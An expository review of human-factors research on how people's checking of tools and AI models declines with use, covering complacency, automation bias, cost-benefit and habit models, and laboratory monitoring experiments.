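# How months of daily use change whether people check what their tools tell them

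## What checking is and how it can be measured

An office worker starts using an AI system that drafts replies to email. In the first week she reads every draft to the end, compares names and dates with the message it answers, and corrects a few mistakes. By the third month she glances at the opening line and presses send. An observer who saw only the sent mail could not tell whether the drafts had improved, she had learned which messages the system handles well, or she had stopped paying attention.

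Researchers have spent decades studying people who use tools that advise them, such as drivers with navigation devices and doctors whose prescribing software warns them about drug interactions. Most of this work is in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The researchers want to know whether people check a tool less as they get used to it, how fast this happens, and whether the decline depends on how reliable the tool is. The answers depend a good deal on what counts as checking.

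### Looking and noticing

Checking, or verification, is any step a person takes to find out whether a tool's output is right before relying on it, such as rereading a draft, opening the source behind a claim or redoing a sum by hand. The check rate, *v*, is the share of outputs that the person examines at all. The catch rate, *s*, is the share of the errors in those examined outputs that the person notices. If the choice of what to examine is unrelated to where the errors are, the person catches *v* × *s* of all errors. For example, someone who examines 80% of drafts and notices half the errors in them catches 40% of all errors. The error rate, *p*, is the share of outputs that are wrong, and reliability is 1 − *p*.

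The office worker who skims still opens every draft. Her check rate has stayed at 100% and her catch rate has probably fallen.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people can look up the evidence against a wrong diagnosis and still accept it. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. For 42 of the students, an automated aid diagnosed each fault. Students had to click to see the readings that would confirm or contradict its diagnosis, so the computer could log which ones each student opened. On average the students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, although 11 of those 18 had opened every reading necessary to see that it was wrong. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since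 13 of the 14 students who worked without the aid did so correctly. Aided students who caught the error slowed down over the readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through them at their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues suspected a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. To test for it, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, stopped the same simulation right after the decision and asked 88 students what they had just seen. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened all the readings they needed, but four of those five could not recall them correctly, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Four people is a very small number, and both experiments come from one laboratory. But only four of the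 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling their readings, so a generally poor memory for the screen is an unlikely explanation. Judged by a log of opened readings, all 16 of the thorough but mistaken students would have counted as good checkers.

### Checking outputs and answering warnings

The literature often mixes two situations. In one, the machine produces something, such as a draft or a route, and the person checks it. In the other, the machine monitors for problems and warns the person, who may or may not read the warning. Attention can fall in both, but for opposite reasons. A manager may approve drafts unread because earlier ones were usually good, while a nurse may silence an alarm without looking because earlier ones were usually false. Findings about alarms therefore can't be applied to drafts without further argument.

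Human-factors researchers distinguish two ways people respond to a warning system. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance as the tendency not to act as long as no alert appears. With a spellchecker, correcting a word because it has a red underline is compliance, and leaving the rest of the page unread because nothing else is underlined is reliance. People who write about AI tools often use "reliance" more loosely, to mean acting on whatever the tool produces.

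Ideally each tendency would depend on its own kind of machine error. Compliance should follow the positive predictive value, the probability that there is a problem given an alert, which false alarms lower. Reliance should follow the negative predictive value, the probability that all is well given no alert, which missed problems lower. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. In some blocks a red or green cue came before each image; in others there was no cue. They measured how readily each student declared a target by the threshold

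*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *H* is the share of real targets that the student reported, *F* is the share of empty images in which the student reported one, and *z* converts a share into standard units on the normal curve. A lower *c* means a greater readiness to say "target". Compliance is the threshold without cues minus the threshold after a red cue. Reliance is the threshold after a green cue minus the threshold without cues. A value of zero means that the cue made no difference.

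In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students relied on them in the group whose red cues were right 95% of the time, but not at all in the group whose red cues were right 75% of the time. The false alarms had apparently made students distrust the green cues as well. Compliance with the red cues, however, stayed about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time.

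Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had found a similar asymmetry among 32 undergraduates who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Two of their alarm systems were each correct in 48 of 80 trials (60%), but one made only false alarms and the other only misses. Students detected failures less well with the false-alarm system. They also tracked the target less well than students with a perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent. A single reliability figure can therefore leave out a difference that affects behavior. These were short sessions with students, who in both experiments learned after every trial whether they had been right, as few people do at work.

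### Complacency, bias, fatigue and habit

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. The usual example is a pilot who trusts the autopilot so much that he neglects to watch it. Checking less can be sensible, so a fall in checking is not always complacency. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful but kept opening the necessary ones, which reduced the effort of checking without making their diagnoses worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

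Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Researchers call the first a commission error, such as when a driver follows a navigation device's directions into a closed road. They call the second an omission error, such as when a proofreader misses a misspelled name because the spellchecker did not flag it. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, since a person who accepts a machine's diagnosis without looking at the readings shows both. But automation bias also includes cases where the person looks at the readings, sees that they contradict the diagnosis and accepts the diagnosis anyway.

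Alert fatigue means that people who receive many warnings come to pay less attention to them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) lists it among the difficulties of hospital software that warns prescribers about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. When a doctor dismisses such a warning and keeps the original prescription, this is called an override. Overrides are often used as evidence of alert fatigue, but a doctor may have a good reason for one, for example if the patient has taken both drugs together for years.

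Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that has no consequence, as when a person stops noticing a clock's chime. It may be one cause of alert fatigue, and lack of time may be another. A habit is an action that a familiar cue triggers with little thought, and habit strength is how automatically the cue triggers it after much repetition. An office worker who reaches for "send" as soon as a draft appears has formed a habit. Habits can also preserve checking, since someone who has looked up every reference for ten years may keep doing so whether or not the references have been good.

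### What the measures record

Nobody can observe checking directly, so researchers use traces of it.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source clicks | Whether a person opened the link behind a claim | Checks from memory or in another program; whether the person read the page |
| Reading time | Seconds between the output's appearance and its acceptance | Interruptions; the greater speed of a practiced reader |
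| Edits | Changes to a draft before use | Careful reading of a draft that needed no change |
| Approvals and overrides | Outputs accepted, or warnings dismissed | Whether acceptance or dismissal was the right decision |
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest, and how long | Whether the person took in what was there |
| Planted errors | Whether a person notices a known fault that someone inserted on purpose | Ordinary behavior, if people suspect a test; real errors of other kinds |
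| Self-report | What people believe or say about their own checking | Lapses that they did not notice or prefer not to admit |

Edits and approvals are the easiest of these measures to collect over months, because software already stores them, but they are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a worker's share of unedited drafts rises from 60% to 90% in half a year. If the company updated the model during that time, the whole rise could come from better drafts. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researcher knows a fault is present, and they give the most direct estimate of the catch rate. But planting many makes the tool less reliable, which changes the behavior under study. The wrong diagnosis in the Berlin experiments was a planted error, and each student encountered only one or two.

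Different measures of checking can also give different results for the same people. Reichenbach and colleagues recorded the time that students took to accept a diagnosis and the share of necessary readings that they opened. Two groups differed in the share of readings they opened, but not detectably in time. In the experiment of Manzey and colleagues, students who caught the wrong diagnosis opened about the same number of readings as those who followed it, but differed in the time they spent on each reading.

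Checking is also hard to measure with AI chatbots because they may offer nothing to click. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for tasks from their own work. ChatGPT only sometimes supplied references, so a low count of source clicks could be due to missing references as much as to the reader's habits. None of the participants who used Google's Gemini used its double-check function, so a log of that button alone would have shown no checking among them, even if they checked in other ways. To keep behavior natural, Visani Scozzi and colleagues told participants the study was about information seeking and revealed their interest in verification only afterwards. But an observer on a video call asked participants to think aloud, which may well have made them more careful than usual. A one-hour session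 also cannot show whether a person's checking declines over months.

Surveys of AI users depend on self-report, which is easy to collect but can miss changes in behavior. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), false alarms affected how far people relied on the system's silence, as in the 2012 experiment, but no corresponding effect appeared in their subjective estimates.

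### Reliability differs from task to task

Whether a given amount of checking is enough depends on how often the tool is wrong, and no single error rate describes current AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

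At 97% reliability, a person who receives 30 outputs a day gets about one wrong output a day. If errors cluster by task, someone who uses a model only for text may see no mistakes for weeks, then give it a photograph of an invoice and trust it as much as they had learned to trust it with text. The percentages do not transfer to email or invoices, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Most people would also notice the errors in this test if they looked, so the main danger here is a low check rate. With a long legal memorandum or a large program, a person may check carefully and still miss the error.

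### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too hard for them to judge unaided. Other AI systems usually do much of the examining. For example, one model may criticize another's answer or break a long piece of work into parts that a person can follow. People still have to check whether the AI examiners are right. Because their time is limited, they often do this by spot check, examining a sample of outputs instead of all of them. The accuracy of a spot check depends on the catch rate, the share of errors the reviewer notices. A reviewer who notices half the errors in a random sample will report about half the true error rate.

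People can also check only some of a tool's output without choosing which parts at random. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that held 546 sittings with 247 students, which would have taken a human examiner about 146 hours. No staff member reviewed a grade before it went on record, and teaching assistants looked at a grade only if the student appealed. Students appealed 23 times across 461 graded results. Thirteen appeals arose from one recurring error, which staff corrected for every student affected. But students whose grades were too high had little reason to appeal, so those mistakes could easily have gone unnoticed.

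## What theory predicts about checking over time

Economics and psychology offer four explanations for why people might check a tool less the longer they use it. They may have worked out that checking is no longer worth the effort. They may have seen so few errors that they have stopped expecting any, or they may be overlooking errors and counting them as successes. Accepting the output may also have become a habit. Each explanation predicts a decline, so a falling check rate alone cannot show which is right, and more than one may apply to the same person. But the explanations differ on how long the decline takes and what would make people start checking again.

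### Weighing cost against benefit

A check costs time and sometimes prevents a loss. Let *c* be the cost of a check and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. With an error rate of *p* and a catch rate of *s*, a check saves *p* × *s* × *L* on average. Checking pays when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

or in other words when the error rate is above *c* / (*s* × *L*).

Suppose the office worker with the email drafts needs one minute to check a draft, notices 80% of errors, and spends 30 minutes clearing up after each error she sends. Her threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 30), or 1 in 24. If fewer than about 4.2% of drafts are wrong, checking takes more time than it saves.

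She does not know the error rate, so she must learn it from the drafts. In the simplest Bayesian version, she starts from a uniform prior, treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* drafts without an error, she expects the next one to be wrong with probability 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1/12 after ten clean drafts and exactly 1/24 after 22. After 23 it drops to 1/25 and she stops checking. She is right to stop if the true error rate is 1%, but if it is 5% she now checks too little, even though she reasoned sensibly from what she saw.

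The figure of 23 depends heavily on the assumptions. If she allowed for the fifth of errors that she misses, she would continue to 29. If an error cost ten hours instead of half an hour, she would continue to 479. If she began with a firm belief that only 3% of drafts are wrong, she would never start checking. Many AI users may be close to that last case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people tended to rely heavily on a chatbot from the first conversations and cut back only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

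A real check can also be long or short. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats it as a search in which the average time to find an error that is there is κ minutes. If repairing an error takes *R* minutes, the best time to spend on a check is

*V* = κ ln(*p* / *p*†), where *p*† = κ / (*L* − *R*),

and zero if the error rate is below *p*†. With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *L* = 600 minutes, the threshold *p*† is about 0.85%. Each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the ideal check by the same 11.5 minutes, until checking stops altogether. Above the threshold, a well-informed worker lets errors through at the constant rate *p*†, however good the tool is. A better tool therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is good enough to use unchecked.

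Lijo also works out how many clean checks would justify stopping. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold *p*†, a person needs about 3/*p*† checks with no errors. For the office worker's threshold of 1 in 24, that means 71 drafts, about three times the 23 she examined. Her 23 clean drafts are still compatible with an error rate as high as 12%.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to verify the result. Very small differences in the ability to spot errors can separate workers who verify from workers who accept everything, even if neither group is biased. On this account, a person can stop checking suddenly. However, colleagues with different skills and stakes would stop at different times, so the average for a whole office could decline gradually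 even if each person stopped overnight. Telling sudden stops from gradual individual declines would require records of each person's checking.

Whether people check depends partly on the effort involved and the reward for being right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when a correct solution earned them more money or when the AI's explanation was easier to follow. The experiments varied effort and reward but did not test the effect of months of use.

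The learning part of the account has weaker support. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions about whether to use an AI's answer. After each decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they expected it to be in future. Their stated expectation did not change in 67.3% of cases. When it did, it moved nearly as far as Bayes' rule implies. Biswas and colleagues caution that people may have changed their minds slightly and given the same round number. Someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly could do the same, since the office worker's estimate falls by less than one percentage point per draft from the ninth clean draft on.

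The formula also leaves out the value of learning from a check whether the tool still works as well as before. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an AI agent's steps, argues that when a tool rarely fails, checks serve less to catch errors than to keep the user's trust accurate. A worker who valued that information would check occasionally even below the threshold. The link between trust and checking is also an assumption. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that earlier work had not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use, where looking up a fact elsewhere is often quick.

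### Small samples of rare errors

If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, about 60% of users will see no errors in 50 uses (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6), so most people's experience will make the tool look more reliable than it is. The other 40% will see an error rate of at least 2%, because even one error in 50 is twice the true rate.

Psychologists distinguish between decisions from description, in which people read the odds, and decisions from experience, in which they know only the outcomes they have seen. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa the same gambles. Half read the odds, while the other half clicked on two buttons as often as they liked, saw an outcome each time, and then chose one button to play for money.

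One of the gambles resembles the decision whether to check. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, like the small effort of a check, or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which loses slightly more on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who clicked. Among those who clicked, all 12 who had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied chose to risk it, compared with only six of the other 13.

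The students clicked a median of 15 times per gamble, too few to reliably see a rare outcome. Across the six gambles, 78% of them saw it less often than expected. They also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare error is seldom among the latest outcomes, so this weighting would lead people to neglect it even after long experience.

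Researchers dispute how much of people's neglect of rare events is psychological. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss the objection that people who click only a few times in an experiment have not seen the rare outcome often enough, so their choices may be reasonable given what they saw. If users of an AI tool overlook rare errors only because each user sees too few, the company could solve the problem by pooling error reports from all users, but pooled figures might not be enough if people neglect rare errors that they have seen.

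An experiment on checking suggests that people neglect errors they have seen. In *Click Or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016) had 48 people decide 100 times whether to check a simulated product for hidden charges. Skipping the check earned 2 points in 90% of trials and lost 11 in the rest, while checking earned 1 point in that 90% and lost 1 in the rest. Checking therefore earned more on average (0.8 points against 0.7) but less in most trials. The share of participants who checked fell from 71% on the first trial to 54% on the second and 23% on the third, and averaged 41% over all 100. The computer displayed the results of both options every time, so participants would have seen about ten hidden charges each and could compare the two options' earnings.

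Roth and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person recalls between one and nine past trials at random and picks whichever option did better in them. Even a sample of nine trials contains no hidden charge 39% of the time. To apply the model to the office worker, suppose she learns of every error, 5% of drafts are wrong, and she remembers five drafts whenever she decides whether to check. Those five include an error only 23% of the time, so she checks 23% of drafts, although checking all of them would be worthwhile. Her checking would drop within the first few uses and then stay at about that level. More experience would not correct it, because she would still remember only five drafts.

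The model also explains a result that cost-benefit reasoning does not. In another experiment by Roth and colleagues, 40 people could accept a gamble with low odds, decline it, or pay to check first. Cutting the cost of a check by 80% raised the check rate only from 17.7% to 27.3%. A small bonus for checking raised it to 60%, although the two changes made checking equally valuable on average. With the bonus, however, checking became the best choice in 75% of trials, whereas with the lower cost it never was.

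### Errors that nobody notices

Roth's participants saw the cost of each skipped check at once. Users of an AI tool often don't, because an unnoticed error looks the same as a correct output. If a user counts unnoticed errors as successes, the error rate she perceives is

*p* × *v* × *s*,

where *v* is her check rate. Take a tool that is wrong 5% of the time and a user who notices 80% of the errors in what she examines:

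| Check rate | Perceived error rate | Share of all outputs that are wrong and get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 3% |
| 25% | 1% | 4% |
| 0% | 0% | 5% |

Each time users check less, the tool looks better, which seems to justify checking even less. This loop can start even with a careful user. The office worker's threshold was 4.2%, so when she checks every draft and perceives an error rate of 4%, she concludes that checking isn't worthwhile, although at the true rate of 5% it is.

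The loop works only if people treat unchecked outputs as evidence that the tool is right. Someone who counted errors only among the drafts she checked would find a 4% error rate whether she checked a few or all of them. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) assumes that checking reveals the truth, while unchecked use leaves a weaker and overly favorable impression. In a simulation of 400 users, a measure of unchecked reliance on faulty answers rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 once users could see that others accepted answers unchecked. Biswas built the favorable impression from unchecked use into the model, so the simulation cannot show that real people form it.

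People can also stop collecting evidence because of an unlucky start. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Because learners repeat what has worked and avoid what has disappointed them, they keep trying something that looks better than it is and learn the truth, but they drop something that looks worse than it is and never discover their mistake.

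People can stop checking because their early checks found nothing. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, a person who notices 80% of errors has a 39% chance of finding none in her first 23 checks. If that happens, she decides that checking is a waste of time and stops, so she no longer gets the evidence that could have changed her mind. People need not stop completely for this to happen. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to learners who take smaller samples of whatever they think is worse.

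In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants' trust in a chatbot depended heavily on feedback. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The questions were hard (students in a preliminary test answered only 47% correctly), and the researchers told participants not to use outside sources. The experiments therefore tested people who could not check the answers, and do not show that people would check less over time.

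Many errors are discovered later even if nobody checks, for example when a program crashes or a customer complains. Suppose the user eventually learns of half the errors she misses. With a true error rate of 5% and a check rate of 50%, she perceives an error rate of 3.5% instead of 2%, and if she stops checking entirely she still perceives 2.5%. The missing-feedback account therefore predicts that checking will fall further for work whose errors stay hidden, such as summaries of documents that nobody else reads, than for equally unreliable work whose errors soon become obvious.

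### Habit

A person may also stop checking without forming any new opinion of the tool. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, use a standard equation for the growth of a habit to calculate, from each physician's past responses to a hospital alert, how strong the habit of dismissing it had become:

*H*(*t* + 1) = *H*(*t*) + α (*a*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)).

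*H* is habit strength, from 0 to 1, and *t* counts the occasions on which the cue appears. The action *a* is 1 if the person performs the habitual act and 0 if not. Each repetition closes a fixed fraction α of the gap between *H* and 1, so early repetitions strengthen the habit most. If α = 0.05 and *H* starts at 0, the office worker's habit of sending drafts unread reaches a strength of 0.51 after 14 repetitions and 0.95 after 60.

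The speed depends on α, which the equation does not determine. Wang and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reaching a strength of 0.95 takes 299 repetitions when α is 0.01 and 29 when it is 0.1.

The equation does not include the error rate. Reliability can affect how a habit starts, since people are more likely to repeat an action that has gone well. But once established, a habit of not checking should continue even if the tool gets worse, and a habit of checking should continue even if it gets better.

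Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009) made the best-known measurements of how long a real habit takes to form, in *How are habits formed*. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a new healthy action and do it once a day after a fixed cue, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch. For 84 days the volunteers rated how automatic the action felt. Of the 82 who supplied enough data, 39 gave ratings that closely fit a curve rising steeply and then levelling off. Their median time to reach 95% of the final level was 66 days, with a range from 18 to 254. Times longer than 84 days are extrapolations. Skipping one day made no lasting difference.

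The median of 66 days is close to what the equation gives with α = 0.05, if one day counts as one repetition. But the volunteers, who wanted to form a habit, performed the action only once a day, so the study cannot separate the effect of 66 repetitions from that of 66 days. If the number of repetitions matters, someone who handles 30 drafts a day could almost completely form the habit of sending them unread in two days. If the brain needs time between repetitions, it could take two months.

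### Tests that tell the accounts apart

| Account | If the tool gets worse without warning | After one noticed failure | What the decline follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit | Checking returns once the user learns of it | Checking returns, unless the record of success is long | Number of clean uses; slower if errors are costly |
| Small samples | Checking rises while recent errors are in mind | A brief rise | The first few uses, then little change |
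| Missing feedback | Those who check least react least | A rise that can sustain itself | Uses whose errors stay hidden |
| Habit | No direct reaction | Hardly any change | Repetitions, or possibly days |

A change in reliability gives a clearer test if some users are told about it and others are not. A user who weighs costs and benefits should react to the announcement at once. One who relies on a few remembered cases may react only until a run of good outputs outweighs what she was told. A user acting from habit may not react at all. Lijo ran a version of this test on an AI model that checked briefs for errors, each containing nine figures. When told the true error rate, the model let no wrong figure through. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The result is weak evidence about human checkers because the prompt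 stated the costs of checking and of errors, which people seldom know so exactly.

The accounts' predictions differ more after a single noticed failure, especially one that follows a long run of success. Suppose the office worker has counted 23 drafts as clean when a customer complains about the 24th. By Bayes' rule, her estimate of the error rate rises from 4% to 7.7%, and she checks again until 23 more drafts have proved clean. After 500 clean drafts, the same complraint raises her estimate only from 0.2% to 0.4%, and she carries on without checking. If she relies on a handful of recent cases, the complaint affects her just as much after 500 drafts as after 23, but the effect soon fades. If missing feedback was the problem, the effect may last, because checking more shows her more errors. If she acts from habit, reading one draft carefully lowers the habit's strength only from 0.95 to 0.91.

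Studies of what people do after a rare event complicate these predictions. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a pattern in human choices that psychologists call the wavy recency effect. After a rare event, people first act as if another were less likely, and this effect is strongest about three trials later. Their sensitivity then grows and peaks 12 to 15 trials after the event. A researcher who looked only at the next few outputs after an AI error could conclude that the error had no effect or that it made people more careless.

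People may also respond to an error by ignoring the tool instead of checking it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, found that participants revised their beliefs in 10.7% of cases on the task after the AI apparently made an obvious mistake, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But after accounting for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

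Researchers can compare heavy and light users who started at the same time to find out whether checking declines with the number of uses or with the time since people started. At 30 drafts a day, the office worker sees 23 clean drafts on her first day and completes 60 repetitions on her second. A colleague who uses the tool once a day needs more than three weeks to see 23 clean drafts and two months to complete 60 repetitions. Even if an error meant ten lost hours, which raised the stopping point to 479 clean drafts, the heavy user would stop checking after 16 working days. If heavy users' checking keeps declining for months, the cause is more likely to be something tied to time, such as a habit that strengthens day by day or regular improvements to the tool. Roth and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people neglect rare events even when they make only one choice a day, so spacing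 out the uses does not by itself keep people checking.

Heavy users may differ from light users in other ways, and some use the tool more because they already trust it. Assigning people at random to use it often or rarely would avoid this problem. Holidays offer an easier comparison, since none of the four formulas predicts a change in checking over days without use. If people check noticeably more or less after two weeks away, something the formulas leave out, such as forgetting, must be affecting them.

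## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automated systems

In a laboratory, researchers decide how often a machine fails and when, so they can test directly whether people's attention follows its reliability.

### Constant and changing reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants manually tracked a moving target and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

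Reliability in this experiment meant the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability noticed substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine had changing reliability.

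The participants with the alternating routine did much better than the two constant groups taken together, which suggests that people don't simply match their attention to average reliability. People may remember that a routine can fail when it keeps getting worse again, but soon stop noticing a steady one. They might then pay less attention to an AI tool that makes the same share of mistakes every week than to one that has good and bad weeks, even if both are equally reliable over a year.

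Participants missed these failures only when they had other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. They could evidently recognize a failure when they looked for one, but with three tasks they attended to the other two. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

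### A single failure

A good tool fails much less often than the routine in that simulation. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman therefore tested whether people would notice a single failure. More participants noticed it in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten, both on a simple monitoring task and on a complex one combined with other work. Participants who did only the complex monitoring task were as likely to notice the failure late in the session as early.

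People's attention lapsed even when they had only one simple task, perhaps from boredom. Psychologists have long known that people who watch for rare signals detect fewer of them as a session goes on, which they call the vigilance decrement. Rest may end such a lapse, so someone who is inattentive after half an hour could be alert again the next morning. In that case, many such lapses would not add up to a decline over months.

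In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) looked for a longer decline. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and in one test had to detect a single failure of the automation over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as participants gained experience with the system and when the automation was more reliable. Levels of reliability that the researchers considered realistic impaired it severely. Participants' trust rose with reliability, and their monitoring got worse as they trusted the system more. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, describes the same two experiments and adds that people who reported using automation more often were worse monitors overall.

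These experiments give the most direct laboratory support for the idea that people watch a machine less when it is more reliable and when they know it better. But when a test includes only one failure, each person either catches it or misses it, so the test gives a poor estimate of how much monitoring declines. More demanding displays also made monitoring worse, and Bailey and Scerbo considered this one of the strongest influences. People may therefore monitor a highly reliable system with simple output better than a less reliable one whose output is hard to follow.

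### After a first failure

Manzey and colleagues used their simulated life-support system to measure how a failure affects later checking. Each session ended with a wrong diagnosis from the automated aid, after which the researchers tested what the 88 students remembered. Half of the students had also received a wrong first diagnosis, while the other half had seen only correct ones until the last. Within each half, some students had seen five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others had seen 20.

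Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, those with an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those without one. Neither group's checking changed detectably during the session. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. A researcher who measured only trust would then have concluded that the failure no longer mattered, although the students who experienced it were still checking more.

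The early failure also affected how many students accepted the final wrong diagnosis:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 students | 3 of 22 students |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 students | 2 of 22 students |

Altogether, nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no detectable difference. Among students who had seen no failure, fewer were misled after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, the opposite of what one would expect if a longer run made them careless. With numbers this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of experience.

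An effect that lasts through 20 correct diagnoses fits Bayesian learning better than reliance on a few recent cases, under which the failure should soon have stopped affecting students. Starting from a uniform prior, a student who has seen one wrong diagnosis in 21 expects the next to be wrong with probability 2/23, or 8.7%. A student who has seen 20 correct ones and no failure expects 1/22, or 4.5%. The failure may also have shown students how to check properly, or started a habit of thorough checking that continued after their trust recovered.

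People who have seen a machine fail may not become more careful about everything it does. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 23 students on a version of the same simulation, in which the aid both raised the alarm when a fault occurred and diagnosed it. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults to about half of the students, while the others received only a warning that it might fail. All of them then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

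Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had already seen the aid miss faults. At the thirteenth fault, the warned students' share had fallen to 22.2%, close to the other group's 18.2%. Experiencing one real failure had apparently made the warned students better at noticing faults, which the warning had not done. Each group had only about a dozen students, but the difference at the tenth fault is too large to attribute to chance.

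The missed alarms had no such effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of all students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, wrong diagnoses during training made students check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them look for unreported faults. By analogy, someone who catches a chatbot inventing a reference may start looking up its references but still trust its arithmetic.

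Students who caught the final wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who accepted it had opened 49%. In this experiment, a log of opened readings therefore helped predict who would catch an error. In the later experiments nearly everyone opened nearly everything, so students who caught an error and those who missed it could not have differed much in this respect. Bahner and colleagues also found no decline over the first nine faults in how much students checked diagnoses or how often they looked at the system while no alarm was on.

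### Rare targets

Even people who examine every output may miss more errors when errors are rare. The evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which a person looks at a picture and decides whether it contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Rare errors correspond to low prevalence, meaning that few of the pictures contain a target. Participants look at every picture, so only the share of targets they catch can change.

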